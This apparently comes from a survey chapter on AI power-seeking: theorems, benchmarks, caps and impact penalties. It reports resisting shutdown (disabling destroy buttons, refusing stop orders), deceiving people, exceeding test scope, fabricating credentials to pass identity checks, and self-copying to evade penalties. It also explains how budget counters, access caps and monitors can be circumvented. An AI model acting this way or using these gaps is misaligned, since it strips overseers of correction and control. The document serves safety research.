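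The AI system then tends to choose actions that raise this total over the long run, but not always the highest-scoring action, because the metric may miss something important about power. Heitzig and Potham tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door separated a person from most of the grid. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without any information about where the person wanted to go. The objective can therefore produce helpful behaviour, but the robot had no opportunity in this test to gain power at the person's expense.

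A follow-up from August 2026, Heitzig and Potham's *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, derives similar formulas from explicit axioms. One axiom is that adding a goal nobody can reach shouldn't change anyone's power. The paper also analyses what such a system would do in simple situations, with some attractive results. If people sometimes gave orders by mistake, the system would ask for confirmation. With a 10% error rate and a patient user, it would carry out an order after one confirmation. It would also avoid offering so many options that people choose badly.

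Other results are less attractive:

- The system would usually disable a button that destroys it, because people would permanently lose its help. It would usually leave a pause button working, but might disable that too if it expected people to use it often or considered its help very valuable.
- It might gain more power than the people it serves. If it did research and shared the results, it might be the only one able to understand and use some of them.
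- It might give people false beliefs about how others will behave, if those beliefs led them to cooperate better.

Heitzig and Potham say it is not clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase total human power by the metric. This is hard to accept for the destroy button. The metric counts the ability to destroy the system as one option among many, so enough help with other goals can outweigh its loss. But people need that option most when the system's estimate of its own helpfulness is wrong, and the same estimate determines whether the button works. Heitzig and Potham warn that a faulty world model could lead to "wishful thinking", and call for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach.

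The metric could also serve as a constraint on a system that pursues some other goal. Heitzig and Potham mention requiring that long-term human power never fall below its starting level, but note that this may be impossible. If a power cut were about to take the server offline, for example, every action open to the agent might leave the operators with fewer options than before. Comparing each action with a default would avoid this problem, since the power cut would reduce the operators' options under the default too. But someone would have to choose the default, and if it was harmful, the agent could meet the requirement while doing just as much harm.

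## Whether agents tend to seek power: theorems and tests

POWER describes what an agent could do from a state, whatever it chooses. Whether agents tend to choose states with more POWER is a separate question, which some researchers have tried to answer by proving how many possible goals favour such choices, and others by testing whether language models take more access than they need.

### Counting goals

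One theorem of Turner and colleagues compares two actions, a and a′, that an optimal agent could take in the same state. Each policy that begins with one of these actions determines how often the agent would visit each state, with later visits discounted. A list of these discounted visit counts is one of the agent's options after that action. The theorem requires that the options after a contain a copy of those after a′, meaning that swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every option after a′ into an option after a. It also requires that no other action in that state leads to the states reachable through a or a′. Under these conditions, among all the ways of rearranging any reward function's rewards among the states, at least as many favour a as favour a′.

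The server meets these conditions if an engineer removes the two waiting steps. Swapping the names of the accounts turns each route through the ordinary account into a route through the administrator account, and the administrator account also leads to Copy and Lock. If γ = 0.5, the single step in an account counts for as much as all the later steps in a permanent state, so an agent can compare the accounts by adding each one's own reward to the highest reward among the permanent states it leads to. Suppose the ordinary account has a reward of 4, Done has 3, Copy has 5 and everything else has 0.

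| Rewards | Ordinary account | Administrator account |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 + 3 = 7 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| With the two accounts' rewards swapped | 0 + 3 = 3 | 4 + 5 = 9 |

The swap reverses the agent's preference, as it would for any reward function that favoured the ordinary account. After the swap, the administrator account has the reward that the ordinary account had, and it leads to the same places and two more, so it is worth at least as much as the ordinary account was. The ordinary account is now worth no more than the administrator account was. Every reward function that favours the ordinary account therefore has a partner that favours the administrator account, and no two share a partner, because a second swap restores the original. Some reward functions favour the administrator account both before and after the swap, as would happen if Copy had a reward of 100.

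With the waiting steps restored, the theorem no longer applies, because renaming states can't make a long route match a short one. Most reward functions can even favor not making the administrator request. Suppose that only the four permanent states have rewards, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and let m be the better of Copy and Lock. The request is better only if Done and Off are both below γ²m. The probability of this is γ⁴m², and m² averages 1/2, so the request is better for a share γ⁴/2 of reward functions, which is 33% for γ = 0.9 and 41% for γ = 0.95. For γ = 0.95, the request still leads to more POWER (0.72 against 0.67), although it is worse for most reward functions. This is possible because POWER is an average, so large gains for some goals can outweigh small losses for most. Turner and colleagues also give an example of an environment where seeking POWER is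 a detour for most reward functions.

Their main theorem is a version for agents that maximise their average reward over the very long run and so lose nothing by waiting. If the server's four permanent states all have different rewards, there are 24 ways to order them, and Off comes first in six. The other 18 give the agent a reason to avoid Off. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. But Done also comes first in only six of the 24 orders, so by the same count, most goals give the agent a reason not to finish its task. The count treats all orders equally, even though developers train agents to finish tasks. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that some orders may be more likely than others.

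### From optimal agents to trained ones

Trained agents are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a similar counting argument can work for agents that aren't. In one example, Pac-Man can go left and die, or go right and end up with either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign values of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four, so an agent that chose the best outcome would survive in four cases out of six. An agent that chose the worst outcome would also survive in four.

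Both agents are retargetable, meaning that rearranging the goal can change the choice. A decision procedure is n-retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if every goal that makes it choose from the first set has n rearrangements that make it choose from the second, with no rearranged goal counted twice. At least n times as many of the rearranged goals therefore lead to the second set as to the first. For Pac-Man, n is 2.

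The result depends on whether the goal concerns outcomes or actions. Suppose a player has five possible moves, and only climbing down a ladder will keep it alive. If its goal assigns values to the moves, most ways of rearranging those values favour one of the other four, and the player usually dies. If the goal instead values where the player ends up, most rearrangements require it to stay alive.

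For a trained agent, the procedure is the training method, which takes a reward function and produces a policy. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which rewards are rare. An early learning algorithm, DQN, never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could have made it leave. A later one, Go-Explore, explores much more of the game and is probably far more retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that agents in 2022 posed no danger of this kind only because they couldn't learn such complex plans.

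Training also rules out many goals, so *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the training-compatible goals, which are the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. These goals can assign any rewards to states that the agent never visited. Suppose the agent reaches a new state, where it can either shut down or go on to any of n states that it can keep revisiting. Rewards are never negative, and shutting down earns its reward only once. If a goal favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for any one of the n states gives a goal that favours avoiding shutdown, because the agent can now collect the larger reward repeatedly. The n possible swaps give n different goals, so at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour avoiding shutdown. For n = 9, that is 90%.

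Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result: the agent has learned a goal, its discount factor is high, and it can't return from the new state to any state it visited in training. This last condition excludes an agent that could return to its usual task. They also assume that training picks a goal at random from the compatible ones, which is the hardest assumption to accept. In CoinRun, which they use as an example, the agents learned to run to the right, a simple pattern that had always worked, rather than an arbitrary goal. The share of compatible goals that would lead an agent to avoid shutdown equals the probability that a trained agent will avoid it only if training chooses evenly among those goals.

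### Objections to the theorems

In his doctoral thesis, Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, drew a strong conclusion from the theorems. He argued that because most possible goals conflict with human goals, an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the step from most goals to a particular agent. He separates three claims:

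- Power would help to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents would pursue power.
- They would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

Arguments for catastrophic risk depend on the last claim, but the theorems mainly support the first. Thorstad points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

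He also questions whether counting states reveals anything about behaviour. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If agents would go in, developers have an easy way to make them safe. But if a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting as much the same, the number of states doesn't determine what it will do, and shutdown being a single state is no evidence that agents will avoid it.

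This is a good objection. POWER on the server had the same weakness, since it changed when the modeller split Done into three states. A defender of the theorems could count only the differences an agent is likely to care about, but would need to know something about the agent's training to identify them.

Thorstad's other main objection is that an agent acts on its own values, not on rearrangements of them. Someone who would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her could have committed many other crimes against her instead, but the number of possible crimes doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, how likely a trained agent is to seek power depends on how likely training is to produce each goal, and the theorem of Turner and colleagues doesn't model training.

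Thorstad expects capable systems trained on broad data to learn enough about morality to avoid the worst goals. He reports that when he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up research. This is weak evidence, because an answer to a hypothetical question doesn't show what a model would do as an agent. Turner's thesis had already pointed out that an AI system may learn what people want without acting on it.

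Thorstad also describes an argument by the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow. Gallow places three constraints on what we may assume about an agent's desires and finds that very few means are useful to nearly all agents. He accepts that highly intelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but disempowering people might reduce those options, for instance by leaving an agent fewer others to interact with. He concludes that we cannot show that agents will seek power in a worrying sense unless we make substantive assumptions about what they want.

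In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends part of the original idea. He considers agents that maximise expected utility and draws their goals at random, without favouring any outcome. Unlike the earlier theorems, his approach doesn't assume that agents collect rewards step by step. He finds that power, on several definitions, is useful for most goals. But he proves that neither power nor anything else with this property can rank every pair of options. When power doesn't rank two options, knowing that agents generally benefit from it doesn't help to predict which one they will choose. The server's waiting steps create a similar difficulty, because the agent has to weigh more options later against fewer options sooner.

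Tarsney argues that predictions of power-seeking should be more reliable for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power. In the extreme case, an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well as it would under any alternative, whatever it wanted. He therefore disagrees with the critics mainly about agents that could realistically take control of everything, and his position is close to theirs on ordinary decisions, such as which account to request.

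The theorems are correct despite these objections, but they describe sets of goals, not any particular system. Policies A and B run on the same server, so a theorem about the server gives the same count for both, even though only policy B requests administrator access. Finding out what a particular model does requires testing it.

### The SysAdmin benchmark

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested seven language models in a setting much like the server agent's. Each model administered a Linux computer in an isolated environment, typing commands and stating its reasons. The researchers defined power-seeking as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned tasks require. For example, a model told to create a user who can only read logs might also give itself unrestricted administrator access. They looked for five kinds of behaviour: self-preservation,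 increased autonomy, resource acquisition, modification of the environment and strategic concealment.

A run consisted of ten tasks in one conversation, with up to 25 turns per task. The instructions included either a threat to terminate the model if it passed fewer than 70% of the tests, a warning that reviewers would look for shortcuts, both, or neither. Each model completed ten runs in each of these four conditions, for a total of 2,800 tasks across all models.

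Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the records and flagged 51 tasks, or 1.8%. Human reviewers agreed with 40 of these. The judge flagged seven tasks in the condition with only the termination threat and 14 or 15 in each of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The table gives the corrected rates and a separately recorded score, from 0 to 1, for resistance to having goals changed.

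| Model | Corrected rate of power-seeking | Resistance to goal modification |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.56% | 0.03 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.54% | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.03% | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.78% | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 0.78% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.28% | 0.03 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.00% | 0 |

More than half of the confirmed cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro. It often started later tasks in the queue before receiving their instructions, guessing what to do from the task names. Azarm and colleagues attribute much of this to hallucination rather than strategy.

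### Deciding what a task needs

Under this definition, someone has to decide how much access a task requires. Policy B's request for administrator access is power-seeking only if its repairs don't require that access. Azarm and colleagues acknowledge that the judge faced the same ambiguity as the models. They found the judge too strict at first and revised its instructions. In the final version, it didn't flag unnecessary use of administrator privileges if this was standard practice.

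Some of the behaviour was hard to classify. When Claude Opus 4.6 fell below the 70% threshold, it sometimes went back to fix earlier tasks and openly gave the threshold as its reason. The judge counted one such case as self-preservation, but an employer might consider the same behaviour diligent.

The stop orders matter more. During some runs, the researchers sent the model a security alert that ordered it to abandon its work and included a code from its original instructions. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60% to 70%. Both questioned whether the order was genuine. Claude objected that it had arrived as a user message instead of a system message, but the researchers had no way to send Claude a system message mid-conversation. Such caution may be sensible, since attackers do send false orders, but an operator in a real emergency couldn't rely on the alert. Azarm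 and colleagues list resistance to oversight as a sign of power-seeking but left these refusals out of their power-seeking rates. If they had included them, they could not have described power-seeking as minimal in either model.

In correcting the rates, the researchers also assumed that the judge had missed no power-seeking. Human reviewers checked 51 of the 2,749 tasks it hadn't flagged, then some more, and found no power-seeking in any of them. The first 51 checks alone show, with 95% confidence, only that the judge missed power-seeking in fewer than about 5.7% of the unflagged tasks, or roughly 157, almost four times the number of confirmed cases. The additional checks lower that limit, but the researchers don't report how many there were.

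They also ran a positive control, a test in which the behaviour is known to be present. In 40 runs, they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire extra privileges, expand its role and ignore signals to terminate. The judge flagged all 40 runs, so it can recognise obvious power-seeking. But a model following such instructions has no reason to hide its behaviour, and the judge was also Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### What a low rate supports

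Grok 4 Fast showed no power-seeking in 400 tasks. If these were independent tests, its true rate would be below about 0.75% with 95% confidence. But the tasks came from only 40 conversations, each with the same ten tasks in the same order. If each conversation counts as one test, the 95% upper bound is about 7% of conversations. Neither figure applies to other kinds of work.

The model's clean record may also be due to a lack of persistence. It usually gave up on a hard task after four or five turns, and it completed at most 43% of the tasks in any condition. Across all models, the rate of power-seeking was 1.0% in tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7% in those that took 16 to 20. Gemini's hallucinations may explain part of this increase. Even so, the increase is a reason not to assume that the low overall rate holds for agents that work for days on difficult problems.

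Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports very different results from a test in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. SysAdmin didn't include this model, and the institute wasn't measuring power-seeking. But a low rate of overreach in routine administration doesn't guarantee a low rate in a hacking exercise.

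### Limited capability as a reason for safety

A model may also fail to take power because it can't. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company doesn't know about. METR, an evaluation organisation, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

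Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed passages, but did neither.

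An advantage of arguing from limited capability is that it doesn't require knowing the model's goal. If a model can't copy itself or get past its monitors, it won't do so, whatever its goal is. Evaluators can test these abilities directly, although they have to assume that the model isn't deliberately underperforming.

The argument from limited capability weakens as capabilities grow. Turner and Tadepalli gave much the same explanation for why agents in 2022 were safe, and current agents can carry out far longer plans. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and that capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) considers a different danger, that AI systems could greatly speed up AI research. METR again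 agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Evaluators therefore have to make the argument from limited capability again for each new model, and at some point it may no longer hold.

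## Caps on resources, access and influence

Operators can enforce a cap, which is an upper limit on what an agent may use, reach or affect. The proof that a cap holds doesn't depend on the agent's policy, so operators don't have to rely on the agent's lack of skill.

### A budget counter

Suppose the server agent may use ten processor-hours a day, and every job it starts has to go through a small program called the gate. The gate keeps a counter b, which starts at the budget B = 10. When the agent asks to run a job that costs c hours, where c is never negative, the gate compares c with b:

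- If c is at most b, the gate subtracts c from b and runs the job.
- If c is greater than b, the gate refuses the job and leaves b unchanged.

We can show by induction that the agent never uses more than B hours. At the start, the agent has used nothing and b = B, so the hours used plus b equal B. A permitted job of c hours adds c to the hours used and subtracts c from b, so the sum is still B. Since c was at most b, b doesn't fall below 0. A refused job changes nothing. So after any number of requests, the agent has used B − b hours, which is at most B because b is never negative.

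The cap can be proved by invariant without proving anything about the network, because the gate blocks any action that would break the invariant. The cap therefore holds for policy A, for policy B and for an agent that retrains itself from one into the other. A disposition is harder to prove because it concerns what the network would request.

Dantas and colleagues reviewed runtime monitors for language-model agents and found that the monitors' guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. A counter has no such limit for the one quantity it tracks, because its balance reflects all earlier spending.

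Resource use is well suited to caps because it can be counted in units. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) gives example caps of 100,000 tokens, 50 calls to outside services, ten rounds of revision and $5.

### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that every action that uses the resource goes through the gate, that the amount each action will use is available to the gate in advance, and that the agent can't change the counter.

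Token budgets are hard to enforce on language models because nobody knows how long a reply will be until the model has finished it. A monitor that checks the total after each call can therefore detect an overrun only after it has happened. In one of Ye and Tan's trials, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor stopped it.

A program can enforce a spending cap by reserving the highest possible cost before each call to a model. The ledger in *Thinking Costs Tokens* (2026) counts the tokens in the prompt, adds the maximum length of the reply, and refuses the call if the total exceeds the remaining budget. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) proves that such a counter keeps reported spending within a dollar limit if the estimate for the prompt is at least what the provider bills, the provider enforces the maximum reply length and reports its charges truthfully,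 and prices stay the same. Khan notes that reasoning models break the condition on length, because providers also charge for hidden reasoning that the maximum doesn't cover.

Khan tested the counter on an agent stuck in a loop of retries with a budget of two cents. Five existing tools overspent in all 30 runs, while Khan's counter never did. Some of those tools limited the number of steps, which doesn't limit their cost. For a single agent, four lines of ordinary Python worked just as well with the same estimates. However, the default estimates were four to six times the actual cost, so the counter could refuse a call that a nearly empty budget would have covered.

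The other two assumptions concern the system around the gate. The gate has to cover every computer the agent can use, because it won't count hours from jobs run on another team's computer. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models worked around restrictions. The counter also has to be stored where the agent can't edit it. An agent with administrator access to the server could probably reset the counter, so the cap on processor-hours depends on a cap on access.

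### Many days and many copies

A correct daily cap can still allow a large total. If five copies of an agent each use ten processor-hours a day for 30 days, together they use 1,500. Operators who want to limit the total need one counter that covers all the copies and the whole month. Ye and Tan state this as a conservation law, in which the combined use of all agents can't exceed the system's budget.

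When one agent hands work to another, the first agent's budget should fall by whatever the second receives. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a software library that applies this rule. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 100 units could give another agent −50 and end up with 150. This error broke the assumption that costs are never negative, and the next version fixed it.

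Copies that use a shared counter at the same time can also exceed the cap. Suppose ten hours remain and two copies each ask for eight. If the gate checks both requests before subtracting either, it approves 16 hours. Khan reproduced this fault in a Python program, which exceeded its cap in all 30 runs. A version that finished each check and subtraction before starting the next never exceeded it.

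Such failures are common enough to matter even if no agent is trying to gain anything. Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of overspending by language-model agents between 2023 and 2026, including one user's unintended bill of about $2,150. The collection doesn't show how often agents overspend, because Khan searched for projects with this problem.

A shared counter also covers only the copies that go through it. If the server agent reached Copy, the copy could run on a computer with no gate.

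### Caps on access

Access includes accounts, permissions and the parts of a network an agent can reach. Counting these is a poor measure of access, because an agent may be able to do more with one administrator account than with a hundred read-only accounts. A cap on access is therefore usually a list of permitted operations.

The proof is again an induction. If the gate blocks everything that isn't on the list, and no permitted operation can extend the list or get around the gate, the agent will never do anything that isn't on it. A permitted operation that extends the list is easy to overlook. Permission to create accounts may include permission to create an administrator, and permission to run programs may include everything those programs can do. Removing a permission later doesn't undo its effects, since an agent may have copied a password while it had access.

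The list of tools available to an agent can change during a task. Sikaroudi tested an airline's customer-service agent that had to get an explicit "yes" before changing a booking. A standard agent was given this rule in its instructions and had all its tools throughout. The Concordat agent received the tools for changing bookings only after the customer's latest message contained "yes" or a close variant. Simulated customers tried to rush both agents, for instance by telling them to stop asking and make the change.

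| Model | Standard agent: runs with an unconfirmed change | Concordat agent: runs with an unconfirmed change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 29 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

The zeros were certain in advance, because the gate and the count of violations used the same test for a "yes". The test is also crude. Sikaroudi points out that it would accept "yes, but not that one", so the proof guarantees only that a word is present, not that the customer has given the consent the airline cares about. Still, the restriction had little effect on how many tasks the agents completed, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

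### The tendency behind the cap

The simplest access cap on the server removes the administrator request. The agent then has only the ordinary account's options, which give it a POWER of 2/3, and the human can always force Off. But the cap only masks policy B's tendency, which would show again if the operators restored the option.

The cap also blocks legitimate repairs that need the administrator account. Operators could allow a specific repair by giving the agent a tool for it instead of the whole account.

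Staying within a cap is different from not seeking power. An agent can stay within its cap and still take all the permissions the cap allows, whether or not its task needs them. Another agent might reach its cap only because its task is large.

If the gate records the requests it refuses, the record can reveal a tendency like policy B's, but removing the option may hide it. In Sikaroudi's first test with Claude Haiku 5.5, the standard agent made unconfirmed changes in 13 tasks. The Concordat agent used the same model but tried to make such a change only once. Its slightly different instructions may explain part of the drop, but it mostly had no tool that could break the rule. Someone who read only the Concordat agent's records might conclude that the model reliably waits for consent.

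An agent blocked by the gate may also look for another route. In the monitoring experiment that Dantas and colleagues describe, agents that failed an identity check made up user identifiers and tried those. The experiment used two fairly small open models, and nobody has repeated it. Of the seven verification and enforcement systems the review compares, six didn't address whether credentials were genuine, and the seventh only partly addressed it.

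The review also describes a system that, instead of refusing a forbidden action, makes the model generate a permitted one. With GPT-5, the system raised compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%.

### Influence has no agreed unit

Influence means effects on people and institutions. An operator can cap the number of messages an agent sends or the number of people it contacts, but neither cap limits the agent's effect on them. One email that persuades an employee to hand over an administrator password might have more effect than a thousand routine notifications.

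Persuasion may also cost almost nothing. *Thinking Costs Tokens* gives a price of $4.50 per million output tokens for GPT-5.4 Mini, so writing a 300-token email would cost about 0.14 cents. Even a tight budget would allow thousands of these emails. An access cap could stop the agent from contacting people at all, but many tasks require contact.

Capping the effect itself would require measuring it. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, explain that this takes a default world for comparison, a measure of the difference, and a model that predicts what each action will do. Physical size is a poor measure of the difference. They describe an AI system whose actions slightly disturb the Earth's motion and so shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If we measured the effect by the amount of matter moved, this would count as far larger than killing everyone.

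One proposal is to track billions of features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange, and require the agent to keep them close to their default values. Someone would have to decide which features to include and how much each one matters. To cap influence, they would also have to predict what people would have believed and done without the agent. A budget counter needs an upper limit on how much of the budget each action uses, and no accepted method provides one for an action's influence on people.

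### Impact penalties

Some researchers use a graded cap, which makes an action less attractive the more it changes the world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

reward − β × d(s; s′).

Here s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state for comparison, d measures the difference, and β sets how much the difference matters. Unlike a budget, the penalty doesn't forbid anything, because a large enough reward can outweigh it. This can be useful because an agent that has to make an omelette can still break eggs, but it will walk around a vase if the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

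A simple choice for d is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But this gives the same maximum penalty to every irreversible action, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the next hundred. Relative reachability instead considers every state y in the environment:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(reach(s′, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

|S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. In the simplest version, reach(x, y) is the highest probability with which the agent could ever get from x to y. The formula is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

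Attainable utility preservation, from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), replaces the states with n auxiliary reward functions. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the measure is

d(s; s′) = (1/n) Σ |V_i(s′) − V_i(s)|,

where V_i(s) is the highest total reward the agent could expect from s under the i-th function. The agent doesn't pursue these rewards, but it pays a penalty for changing how well it could. Turner reports that the method produced cautious and effective behaviour even with randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The idea is that an agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals often preserves its ability to pursue the right one, in case its designers need to correct the goal later.

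The absolute value makes a large difference on the server. Suppose the baseline is to request the ordinary account, from which the agent can reach three of the nine states, counting the account itself. If the agent instead requests the administrator account, it enters the first waiting state, from which it can reach seven. It loses one state, the ordinary account, and gains five. Relative reachability counts only the loss, so the penalty is 1/9 of β. If each auxiliary reward is 1 for reaching a particular state, with no discounting, attainable utility preservation also counts the gains, so the penalty is 6/9 of β. Relative reachability therefore does little to discourage this agent from gaining options.

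Even the second measure has a loophole. Naiff and Goel report an earlier result that an agent can avoid a penalty on its own gains by creating another agent, because the penalty doesn't count what the new agent can do. The server agent could do this by copying itself.

### Choosing the baseline

Three choices of baseline are common, and each has known failures.

| Baseline | Known failure |
|---|---|
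| The state in which the agent started | Interference: the agent prevents changes that it didn't cause |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent undoes its own useful work |
| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent has no reason to undo harmful side effects |

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the first two failures with conveyor belts. In one example, a dish of sushi moves towards a hungry customer. Eating it is irreversible, so an agent judged against the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt. In the other, the agent is rewarded for rescuing a vase that is about to fall off the end. The agent rescues the vase and collects its reward, but the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so the agent puts it back on the belt to return to that baseline.

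If the penalty compares the outcome only with what would have happened had the agent skipped its latest action, the agent no longer has a reason to put the vase back. The comparison has to include later effects, because a vase the agent has just placed on a belt is still intact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, point out that some offsetting is desirable. An agent that opens the front door to go shopping should close it before the wind knocks over a vase inside. With this baseline, the agent receives the whole penalty when it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't reduce it.

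One proposed remedy keeps the baseline in which the agent never acted, but rewards the agent at every step after it completes the task. Lindner and colleagues warn that this reward would give the agent a reason to resist being switched off. They also note that doing nothing isn't always safe, for example when the agent is driving a car. In a chaotic environment, almost any action leads to a very different future from inaction. A strong penalty would then stop the agent from acting at all, while a weak one might allow serious harm.

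### Calibrating a penalty

A designer also has to decide how large the penalty should be. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust it while the system runs. At each step, an agent proposes several actions, and one of them is a safe fallback, a₀. Overseers, which can be weaker AI models, give every action a score. The system then chooses the action with the highest value of

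U(s, a) − λ Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|,

where U is the agent's own score for action a and q_i is the score from overseer i. This has the form of attainable utility preservation, but the overseers can score anything, including how suspicious a piece of code looks.

After each step, the system receives the loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action was a violation and 0 if it wasn't. It then changes λ to λ + η(ℓ − α), where α is the target rate of violations and η is the step size. A violation raises λ, and a step without one lowers it slightly.

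The guarantee follows from another counter argument. Suppose that above some threshold L, the penalty always outweighs the agent's preference, so the system chooses the fallback. The fallback never causes a violation, so λ can only fall while it is above L. If λ starts at λ₀, no higher than L + η, it can never rise above L + η. But λ also keeps a running total of violations above the target, so that total has a limit too. Over T steps, the average loss is at most

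α + ((L − λ₀)/η + 1)/T.

If α is 5%, T is 300 and L is three step sizes above λ₀, there can be at most 15 + 3 + 1 = 19 violations. The bound holds however the situations arise, even if an adversary chooses them.

Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches, each with a different amount of effort. Half the time, on average, the researchers secretly told Sonnet to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch, and the lowest-effort patch was the fallback.

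| Target rate of flawed patches | Actual rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the fallback | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The actual rates were close to the targets, but safety greatly reduced performance. With a 5% target, the system solved only 2.3 percentage points more problems than by always using the fallback. Without oversight it solved 17 points more, although many of the patches it chose were flawed. In a text-based game with ethical choices, targets of 5%, 10% and 15% gave violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%.

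The guarantee requires that the fallback always be safe and that the numbers of states and actions be finite. Every other action must also be scored differently from the fallback by at least one overseer. If a flawed patch got the same scores as the fallback from every overseer, no value of λ would exclude it.

The system also needs feedback on its violations. In the experiment it received feedback on every one, because the researchers had planted the flaws themselves. Overman and Bayati show that the bound gets only slightly worse if the feedback arrives late or contains random errors that average out. Unnoticed flaws don't average out, because each is recorded as a success. If reviewers found only half the violations, a recorded rate of 5% would mean a true rate of 10%.

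Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the method isn't well suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls a long-run rate. On the server, a single move to Lock would be permanent, and raising λ afterwards wouldn't restore the operators' access.
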